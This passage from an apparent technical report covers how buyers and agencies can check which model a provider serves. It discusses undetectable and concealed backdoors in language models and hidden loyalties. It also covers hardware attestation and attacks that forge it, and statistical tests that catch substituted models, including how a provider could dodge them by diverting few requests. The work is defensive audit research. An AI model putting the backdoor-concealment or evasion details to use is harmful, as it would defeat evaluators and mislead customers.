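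Access to the training data allows a more direct test. Banerjee suggests running the entire dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. This would take a lot of compute for a large model's full training data, but little for the fine-tuning company's much smaller dataset. If the company still had the contractor's examples, it could ask the model each question and compare the answers with the official deadlines. The test would fail if the contractor had deleted those examples. It could also miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data, and researchers have shown that such backdoors are possible.

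### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. They gave separate results for testers who can only send inputs and testers who can inspect the weights.

The result for testers without the weights applies to any model. The attacker takes an ordinary model f and adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input x:

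f′(x) = the attacker's chosen output, if x carries a valid signature; otherwise f′(x) = f(x)

Only the attacker has the private key, so anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding any input on which the two models differ. A tester with the weights might notice the added check but still couldn't activate the backdoor.

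The result for testers who have the weights is more surprising, but it covers only certain simple networks. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on clean data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the procedure uses. For every efficient test T,

|Pr[T accepts the honest model] − Pr[T accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ ε(n)

where n measures the size of the attacker's secret and ε(n) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. The test therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing, even with all the weights and the training data. For one type of network, which trains only its final step on top of fixed random calculations, the proof assumes that a problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard. The paper has a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different hard problem.

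These results rule out an efficient scanner that can certify every model from an untrusted developer as free of backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare detectors only on a given class of backdoors, because no detector can be complete.

The theorem shows only that some backdoors are undetectable. The proof for testers who have the weights doesn't cover a large language model fine-tuned on poisoned text. Such a model learns its trigger from examples, with no cryptography to protect it, and the resulting backdoor is often crude. The model may repeat the poisoned examples, respond to half the trigger or become easier to jailbreak.

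Hiding these traces is possible in theory but can be difficult in practice. Hughes and colleagues tried to train backdoored models to match the original on all ordinary inputs. Excluding the largest model, backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68 percent of the time. Backdoors that switched off refusals worked only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent without the extra concealment. The method also ruined every version of the largest model, which had 8 billion weights. A more skilled attacker might do better.

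A buyer can also try to prevent an undetectable backdoor. The attack on simple networks requires control of the random numbers used in training, so a buyer could supply the random seed and have someone verify that the developer used it.

### Loyalties that favour a government's own officials

Even with better tools, an evaluator needs a reason to look for planted behaviour. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the federal bodies able to test leading models all belong to the executive branch, so they have strong reason to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for.

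The executive branch also has power over the companies. It licenses chip exports, enforces antitrust law and awards contracts, including 2025 Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. The foundation argues that no official would have to ask for a secret loyalty, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. The foundation therefore wants Congress to give the testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body.

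The argument includes a motive and a means, but no case in which a government has sought such a loyalty. Its main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Two lower courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and didn't decide whether the pressure was lawful.

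Banerjee and Aarne see the government mainly as a source of help, because companies have too little commercial incentive to invest in these defences. They recommend government-led tests that try to poison models. This makes sense for foreign attackers, but it doesn't answer the objection about loyalties to officials. The powerful insiders they worry about are mainly company executives, who may be able to override security controls.

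The foundation also suggests that companies would benefit from outside audits, because they could truthfully tell officials that nobody could plant a backdoor without being caught. Current methods don't justify that promise. An independent evaluator who could only question the model would probably miss a narrow loyalty, as Lamerton and Roger's auditors did. Congress would therefore have to give the new body access to the weights and, ideally, the training data.

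## Checking which weights are loaded with hardware attestation

The hosting provider might verify the signed benefits model on disk and then load a different one. So far, the agency's only evidence of which model was loaded is the provider's own record. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware can also sign an attestation of what it has loaded, which can give the agency better evidence than the provider's record.

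AI services usually use a confidential virtual machine, which is a complete virtual computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) that NVIDIA's confidential GPUs work only with such a machine running on an Intel or AMD processor.

### An attested start

Suppose the provider runs the benefits model on one NVIDIA GPU and an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. An attested start could work as follows:

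1. The processor hashes the contents that the virtual machine starts with, which are normally just its firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the serving program. The processor keeps a running record of these hashes.
3. The serving program hashes the weight files and compares the result with a hash fixed in its own code. If the two differ, it stops.
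4. The GPU signs a report on its own hardware and firmware. The virtual machine checks this report before it copies any weights to the GPU.
5. A verifier checks the signatures on the CPU and GPU reports and compares the hashes in them with published values.
6. If everything matches, the agency's software opens a connection. If the provider stores the weights in encrypted form, a key service makes the same comparison earlier, before it releases the key.

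The running record in step 2 sits in four registers, which enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes. Each starts at zero, and software can add to it but can't overwrite it:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

where H is the hash function, x is the item that is about to run and ‖ means joining two values together. The final value depends on every item and on their order. If someone changes the operating system, the register ends up with a different value, and no program that runs later can restore the expected one.

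Intel describes two independent verifiers for step 5, its own service for the CPU report and NVIDIA's for the GPU report. The GPU check relies on a secret key that NVIDIA builds into each chip. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its reports. The verifier then follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

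### What the CPU and GPU reports measure

An Intel attestation report covers the virtual machine's starting contents, the TDX module (the Intel software that manages these machines) and a field called report data, which the virtual machine fills in itself (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, *PAL*M*, 2026). The report also includes the registers from step 2. The report data field holds only 64 bytes, enough for a hash but not for a file.

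NVIDIA lists three kinds of GPU measurement: the fixed hardware configuration, the firmware, and the state of the hardware after it starts up. The attestation report has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component.

Neither report includes the weights by default. The measurement in *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, covers the firmware, operating system, initial files and programs. Weights could be among those files, but providers often download them separately after the machine has started. The GPU report doesn't cover them at all. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that when every measurement matches, the verifier can conclude that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device in confidential mode and in an expected state. A server could pass that test whether it runs the benefits model or a cheaper one.

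The GPU's hashes are also hard to interpret. NVIDIA's reference files give them generic names such as "Measurement_1", which don't identify the component. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a developer who had read the checking software's source code still asked what some of the values covered. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a result that lists the driver and firmware versions and marks the measurement comparison as "success" or "fail". The customer therefore learns whether the GPU matches what NVIDIA published, but can't independently judge whether the firmware is safe, because most of it is closed-source.

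A failed comparison can be equally hard to interpret. NVIDIA warns that some GPUs permanently switch off faulty memory channels during a repair, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change, so a genuine GPU can fail attestation. An operator who has seen several such failures might dismiss one that signals a real problem.

### Connecting the weights to the report

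The simplest approach, used in step 3, is to include the expected hash in the serving program. The processor has measured the program, so its report indirectly covers the hash. The agency, or someone it trusts, has to read the program's published source code and confirm that it produces the measured program and that the program loads only weights that match the hash.

The hash must not be stored in a settings file outside the measured software. If it is, the operator can replace the weights, edit the file to match and still obtain a report with the expected measurements. The same problem arises if the operator can choose the model with an unmeasured start-up option.

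Alternatively, the serving program can hash whatever weights it loads and put the result in the report data field. A simple version would be

report data = H(n ‖ K ‖ w ‖ g)

where n is a random number from the agency, K is a public key that the virtual machine has just created, w is the hash of the weights and g is the GPU's report. The provider sends these values along with the CPU report, and the agency's software recalculates the hash. It then compares w with the fine-tuning company's signed manifest, or with the conversion record if the provider has quantized the model. The agency still has to check the program's measurement, because a dishonest program could report one hash and load different weights.

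Chantasantitam and colleagues built a more general version on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Their system hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, adds the GPU's evidence and has the processor sign the result. The operation can be a chat session, fine-tuning or quantization. If the provider quantized the benefits model this way, the processor would sign a statement that a known program turned file A into file B, so nobody would have to repeat the conversion to check it.

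The same system can cover training data that is too large to fit in protected memory. Training software usually reads such data in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so the system uses a hash that depends on which records the software read but not on their order. It added less than 11 percent to the running time of common operations. Chantasantitam and colleagues' formal analysis, which excluded physical attacks, confirmed that a dishonest provider can't forge the evidence if the hardware is sound.

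### Connecting a customer's session to the machine

A dishonest provider could keep one properly attested server, show its report to every customer, and send their questions to a cheaper model elsewhere. To rule this out, a customer needs to confirm that the machine in the report is the one that receives its questions.

The key K in the formula above serves this purpose. The virtual machine creates the matching private key inside the TEE and never releases it. The agency's software encrypts each question so that only that private key can decrypt it, and the virtual machine returns the answer over the same protected connection. The random number n shows that the report is new, since an old report couldn't contain it.

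The encrypted connection has to end inside the virtual machine. Many web services decrypt requests at a gateway and distribute them among servers, but a gateway outside the TEE could read the agency's questions and send them anywhere. If the provider runs 50 servers, the agency's software also needs evidence for each one that might answer. Whoever reviews the serving program must also check that it can't forward questions to another model.

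The agency can't set any of this up alone. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for AI services and found that customers couldn't adopt any of the hardware or cryptographic protections against a provider without the provider's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise presents TEEs as a possible way to prove which model a provider runs, but one that depends on providers adopting them.

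### What outsiders can verify in existing systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised to publish the software images for every production release and to record their measurements in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Before sending a request, a user's device automatically checks the server's attestation against that log, and it encrypts the request only to servers that match. Researchers can inspect the published images.

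This is close to what the agency needs, although Apple's promise was about the code that runs on its servers. Someone checking a particular model would have to confirm that the measurements cover its weights too. Users also depend on Apple for the chips, the software and the keys that certify them.

Phala sells confidential computing for AI on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. It documents the fields in its attestation reports, including a hash of the TDX module, a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory and configuration, and the security patch level. Customers can check these fields against expected values, but the fields identify the model only if the application connects the weights to the report.

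AI laboratories have published designs for hardware attestation more often than they have released services that customers can check. In 2024, OpenAI called for GPUs that can prove they are genuine, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reach the chip. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published research on running models inside confidential virtual machines. Both designs mainly aim to keep weights or users' data secret, and a laboratory could adopt either without giving customers any evidence of which model answered them.

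| System | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The published software, the public log and each server's attestation | Apple's chips and certification keys |
| Phala | The CPU and GPU reports for a customer's application | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, and the application's own check on its weights |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's designs | The published description | Whether and how the laboratory has built it |

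### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for controlling where a model can run. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), it is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. The weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has approved.

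The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements of the serving software. The developer signs it together with a custodian, who runs the service that holds the decryption key. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how the key is released:

1. The serving machine requests a random challenge that it can use only once.
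2. It creates a temporary public key and returns an attestation that covers the challenge, the key and its software. The manifest can require evidence from the GPU as well.
3. The key service checks the signatures, certificates and measurements, and makes sure that nobody has revoked them.
4. If they all pass, the service encrypts the model's key so that only this machine can read it. Someone who passes along another machine's report gets nothing usable.
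5. The machine has to renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

Siddique told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer", so its main purpose is to prevent theft. It would only partly help the agency. If the fine-tuning company used it for the benefits model, the hosting provider could decrypt the weights only inside approved software. But the key exchange would not stop the provider from answering the agency's questions with a different, unencrypted model, so the agency would still need a connection to the attested machine.

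OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. But the public demonstration runs the key service and the serving machine as one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence, a placeholder key, and no real weights or protected hardware. When Siddique ran it, the program released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one.

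The 91 public tests also passed, but they check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's evidence. They therefore show only that the software makes the right decision about the evidence it receives. A developer would have to test the hardware they plan to use to find out whether it produces trustworthy evidence.

Siddique points out two further limits. An approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't make it safe, so an approved program with a function for exporting the weights could still export them. And the demonstration's "expired" status doesn't prove that a real server would erase the key from memory.

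### How much attestation slows a model down

Published measurements mostly show that confidential computing is fast enough on well-configured systems, although providers have been able to argue otherwise. Default settings can slow it considerably.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with confidential computing on and off. For most typical queries, the protection slowed the models by less than 7 percent. The slowdown was largest for the smallest model and close to zero for a 70-billion-weight model on an H100. The wait for the first token rose by 18 to 26 percent on the two smaller models, but for the smallest model on the H100 it rose only from 24 to 29 milliseconds.

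Results on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs have varied more. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured losses of 13 to 27 percent on a B300 under heavy load, but only 1.1 percent when requests arrived at a limited rate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that standard serving software could lose 30 to 40 percent on a B200, but that careful configuration reduced this to between 1 and 3 percent.

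| GPU and set-up | Loss of speed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-billion-weight model | 6.9% | Zhu, Yin and colleagues |
| H100, 70-billion-weight model | None measurable | Zhu, Yin and colleagues |
| B300, 27-billion-weight model, heavy load | 13% | Yin and Wang |
| B300, mixture-of-experts models, heavy load | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |
| One B200, standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
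| One B200, modified software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

The GPU's own calculations run at almost full speed. The delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, because every transfer has to pass through an encrypted channel. Yin and Wang measured a fixed delay of about 330 microseconds per transfer, even for a few bytes. Serving software is designed to overlap its many small transfers, which the encrypted channel doesn't allow. The delay takes up a larger share of the total time on faster GPUs because they finish everything else sooner. Changing one scheduling setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed for the 27-billion-weight model.

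Loading a model can slow down much more. A 120-billion-weight model took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with standard software, and 8.4 seconds after Yin and Wang redesigned the loading process. A similar speedup would help a provider that wanted to restart servers often and so recheck their weights.

All three studies come from companies that sell confidential computing, Phala for the first two and Confidential.ai for the last. But Phala had no commercial reason to exaggerate the losses it reported, and the companies broadly agree on the cause. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation itself takes, but it happens mainly when a machine starts or a customer connects, so it should matter little over a long session.

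### Physical attacks since 2025

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a key from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They used a device that sits between the processor and its memory, and built it from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

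With the key, they could sign any report. They ran AI software with no protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not compromise NVIDIA's own key. The attack worked because the CPU report connects a GPU report to a particular machine, and they could forge the CPU report. The software they attacked used dstack, Phala's toolkit for confidential applications. In the benefits example, a provider with a stolen key could report the hash of the signed model while running any model it wanted.

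*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces this attack, and a related one called Battering RAM, to the way server processors encrypt memory. Under the same key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. Intel's older technology for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with each write, but it protected only a small amount of memory. Battering RAM and another 2025 attack, WireTap, work only on older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek. *TEE.fail* showed the same problem in DDR5, which current servers use.

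Intel and AMD published advisories, but SC Media reports that neither plans to issue a fix, because they consider physical attacks out of scope for these products. Intel had already stated in its TDX white paper that TDX doesn't defend against physical attacks that replay old memory contents. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory. The only complete solution is to replace the hardware.

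In the meantime, customers can ask where the hardware is. These attacks require installing a device in the server, so a machine in a guarded data centre is much safer than one in an unknown location. Some services now verify that a processor is in a recognized cloud facility, or accept reports only from approved processors.

Attestation works well if the hosting provider rents its servers from a large cloud company. The provider's staff can't touch the machines, so they would need help from inside the cloud company to forge a report. If the provider owns the data centre, the party that the agency is trying to check controls physical access to the machines. Attestation is then much weaker evidence if the provider is determined to cheat, though it still makes a casual swap of the weights harder and catches honest mistakes.

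### Attacks that need no physical access

Guards don't help against an attack that uses only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. It extracts the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys, and anyone with that secret could sign convincing false reports. A cautious verifier would reject all reports from Milan processors, even if the processors appear fully updated.

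Key services such as the one in the Weight Custody Manifest have the same problem. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the real hardware or from an attacker who has stolen the key. OPAQUE acknowledges the physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in the connection between the processor and an H100 GPU. The commands are encrypted, but some of the information used to manage them is not. Someone who controls the server could see when commands run and might be able to reorder, repeat or omit them, which could interfere with the model's operation. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the rest of the information. They didn't show that anyone could use these weaknesses to replace a model's weights.

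Large models need several GPUs, which raises another problem. On the B300, software on the provider's side controls the switches that carry data between GPUs. Yin and Wang report that customers can verify each GPU but can't verify this software or the routes it sets up. Connections between the GPUs can be encrypted, so this doesn't automatically expose the weights, but customers still have to trust the provider for part of the system.

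### Changes to the weights after the check

Attestation describes what the machine had loaded when it produced the report. If something changes the weights in GPU memory a minute later, the report still passes verification.

Sources disagree about whether confidential mode encrypts GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there. Yin and Wang, drawing on the work of Gu and colleagues, say that the GPU restricts access to the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. The second account is based on a detailed examination of the H100 and fits the finding that confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations. Blocking access stops the server's operator from reading or writing the weights in the normal way, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a bit-flipping attack such as GPUHammer.

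GPUHammer works only if the attacker shares the victim's GPU. In the setup that Gu and colleagues tested, a confidential virtual machine has the GPU to itself, so another customer couldn't run the attack. An attacker who broke into the virtual machine could, and the serving software is a plausible way in because it processes text from strangers.

NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer in 2025 by advising customers to turn on the memory's error correction, which repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000 GPU used in that attack, error correction can slow AI models by up to 10 percent and uses about 6 percent of the memory. An agency could ask its provider to confirm that it is on, and ask for a report that covers the setting.

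The provider could also recheck the weights while the model is running. At the transfer speed Yin and Wang measured on the B300, about 12 gigabytes per second, copying the 16-gigabyte benefits model back to the processor would take roughly 1.3 seconds, plus the time to hash it. Serving software often rearranges weights as it loads them, in which case the hash wouldn't match the original file's. The program would have to calculate a new reference hash immediately after loading and keep it inside the TEE. Repeating the check every hour would limit how long an altered model could go unnoticed, but an attacker who restored the original bits before the next check would escape detection.

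## Testing a hosted model from outside

Attestation works only if the provider sets it up. If the provider refuses, the agency can still send questions to the endpoint and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the weights, or with trusted samples of the model's output. This costs little, but it never gives certainty, because two servers running the same weights can answer the same question differently.

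### What the provider owes the customer

Zhou and colleagues call the property that these tests look for service integrity. Under their definition, published in November 2026, a service has to meet two conditions for every request x in the customer's workload:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

The upper line limits the distance D between the answers of the actual system S and those of M*, the model in the contract, to ε. The lower line requires that customers pay the published price, and only for the tokens the service used, where τ_S(x) is the number of those tokens, π is the published pricing formula and c(S, x) is the amount charged.

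Some models write hidden reasoning before their visible answer. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which the hidden tokens often outnumbered the visible ones by more than ten to one. Customers can test only the visible answer. They also pay for the hidden tokens but can't count them, so they can't check the bill.

### Which defences customers can use alone

The definition comes from Zhou and colleagues' review of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models. They searched four databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 268 papers in full and kept 91. They found another 29 by following references and running targeted searches. Of the 120 studies, 52 are on attacks, 50 are on defences and 18 are measurement studies.

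Twenty of the 50 defences protect customers against the provider, but customers can use only six of those 20 without the provider's help. Five of the six protect privacy by disguising sensitive parts of a prompt or keeping them on the customer's own computer, but they don't help to identify the model. The sixth, the statistical test in Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024), checks service integrity. Other ways to check service integrity, such as cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer, need the provider to take part.

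This count probably understates what customers can do. One author classified all the studies and another rechecked 30 of them, and one of the points they agreed on least was whether customers could deploy a defence on their own. The review also lists LLMmap, which identifies a model from its answers to eight carefully chosen questions, as an attack on the provider's secrets, but customers can also use it to check what they are buying. Other tests were published after the review's search ended. Still, only seven of the 120 studies dealt with service integrity.

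### Simple checks that fail

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues found that models often gave their family name and developer correctly, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also put a false identity in the system prompt. When Cai and colleagues did this to three models, naming them as Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

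Standard benchmarks aren't sensitive enough to detect quantization. On a broad test of knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2 percent at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish text written by quantized models from text written by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance.

### How model equality testing works

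Gao and colleagues compare many answers at once instead of judging each one. Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 short pieces of Wikipedia text in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect about ten continuations of each prompt from the reference model and ten from the endpoint, with the same sampling settings.
3. For every pair of continuations of the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token or character.
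4. Combine the counts into a single distance between the two sets.
5. Mix the two sets together, split them at random and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times to find out how large a distance luck alone can produce.
6. Conclude that the models differ if a distance at least as large as the real one is rare enough among the random splits.

The count in step 3 is called a string kernel, k(y, y′), where y and y′ are two continuations. The distance in step 4 is the maximum mean discrepancy:

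MMD = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the endpoint's set) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

Suppose two reference continuations share 12 tokens on average, two continuations from the endpoint share 14, and one from each share 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. (The published test also rescales the counts.)

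Step 6 needs a significance threshold. Gao and colleagues used 0.05 in their simulations, so the test wrongly flags an unaltered model up to 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, it detected quantized or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4 percent. Watermarking shifts a model's choice of words to leave a detectable signal. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but few customers would object to that change.

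It also detected more than half of the models that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Detection worked even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because fine-tuning on one subject slightly changes how a model writes about others.

### The 2024 audit of Llama providers

Gao and colleagues used this test in mid-2024 to audit 31 endpoints serving four Llama models, and flagged 11 of them. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at both 32 and 16 bits, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They lowered the threshold to 0.01 and repeated each test ten times. For the most expensive endpoint, a test cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts.

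| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. Only Fireworks and Together had disclosed techniques that could change their output. Liang co-founded Together, which had no endpoints flagged. The paper declares this and says Together didn't see the results before publication.

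These results are more than two years old, so they are poor evidence of what the same companies serve today. An agency that needs current evidence has to run the test again.

### How many queries a test needs

A simplified test shows how the number of queries depends on the size of the change. Suppose the agency repeatedly asks a model to name a random colour. The reference model answers "blue" 60 percent of the time and the endpoint answers "blue" 45 percent of the time. With n queries, the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

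√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049 for n = 100

The gap of 0.15 is about 3.1 standard errors. If the endpoint were serving the claimed model, a gap that large would occur about once in 450 tests, so the agency would have good reason to complain.

Now suppose the provider sends only a fifth of requests to the substitute. The endpoint answers "blue" 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 45 = 57 percent of the time, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. To reach the same confidence, the agency needs

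n ≈ 0.24 × (3.06/0.03)² ≈ 2,500 queries

Detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many queries. If the provider diverted only 1 percent of requests, the agency would need about a million queries.

Cai and colleagues saw the same effect in model equality testing. When 8-bit models produced a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the endpoint about 5 percent of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. They also point out that a provider could divert fewer requests whenever it suspected an audit.

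The calculation assumes that the agency knows the reference rate precisely. If it had estimated the 60 percent from only 100 answers, the original gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An agency that tested 50 honest endpoints every week for a year would see about six gaps of 3.1 standard errors or more by chance, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing a provider.

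### Moonshot's tests of companies that serve Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many other companies sell access to them. Kimi K2's performance varied between vendors, and customers couldn't easily check it, so Moonshot AI built a public test. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* announces an update to that test, which measures tool calls, in which a model sends a request to other software, such as a database search.

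Each vendor receives the same requests. The test compares when its model calls a tool with when Moonshot's own service does, using

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also made. It then checks whether each call has the required format. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives an F1 of 0.73 as the rough pass mark. This is lenient enough to allow for random variation, so the test is better at finding faulty software than a subtle change to the weights. In results from November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists 1,958 tool calls from its own service and 1,703 from Fireworks, all in the correct format.

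A later version, released with the Kimi K2.6 model, has six checks covering sampling settings, reading text in images, understanding images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the poor scores users had noticed came from incorrect sampling settings. After Moonshot enforced the right settings on its own service, it still found "widespread" differences between vendors. Moonshot competes with these vendors, but it has published most of the test, so the vendors can check its results.

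### Why honest providers fail

In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the official Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a popular serving program, and tried Moonshot's test. The engineer's copy made 218 valid tool calls, compared with almost 1,300 from Moonshot's own service.

The serving program, not the weights, caused the low number of valid tool calls. The program left out the marker that signals the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's message instead. Empty messages in the conversation history turned into stray code, and the program discarded some valid tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After fixes to the chat template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

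Some of the remaining gap came from Moonshot's own service, which corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them and prevents the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. A vendor's results can therefore differ from Moonshot's even when the vendor runs exactly the published weights.

Rounding differences can also cause false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of the same models, always selecting the most probable token. The outputs never matched exactly.

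Service integrity allows for such differences through ε, but model equality testing doesn't. It checks whether two models differ at all, so with enough samples it will flag a harmless change. If different rounding lowered the rate of "blue" from 60 to 59 percent, 100 queries wouldn't reveal the change, but after 25,000 the gap would be more than three standard errors.

The agency can reduce this problem by running the reference model with the same precision, serving software and settings as the provider. It can also measure the distance between two servers it knows are honest, and complain only if the provider's endpoint is clearly further than that from the reference model.

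### Resellers of closed models

Some resellers offer cheap or unrestricted access to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the most popular resellers. LLMmap matched 11 of the endpoints to a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Model equality testing against the official services flagged 11 of the 24 endpoints on mathematics questions and 16 on science questions.

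Zhang and colleagues measured how often the methods were wrong on six endpoints they set up themselves, three serving the stated model and three serving substitutes.

| Method | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, LLMmap would produce fewer than one false mismatch on average across 24 honest endpoints, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably real. But two of them matched a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has no obvious reason to substitute a larger model, so these two may be errors.

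A match with the advertised model doesn't guarantee good answers. LLMmap matched the model at all three resellers to Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet accuracy on medical questions was about 37 percent at the resellers and 84 percent on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. The resellers may have used different settings, or a model that LLMmap couldn't distinguish from the real one.

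Benchmarks can miss substitutions too. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored within 2 points of the real GPT-4o-mini on science questions, but 3 percent on competition mathematics, where the real model scored 14 percent. A customer who tested only science questions would probably not have noticed the difference.

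### Comparing log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The tester runs the same text through a reference copy and calculates

d = |log p_endpoint − log p_reference|

for each token. In the colour example, the endpoint would directly report a probability of 0.45 for "blue" instead of 0.60. A single query could then reveal what otherwise takes about 100. If a fifth of requests went to the substitute, 20 queries would have a 99 percent chance of reaching it at least once.

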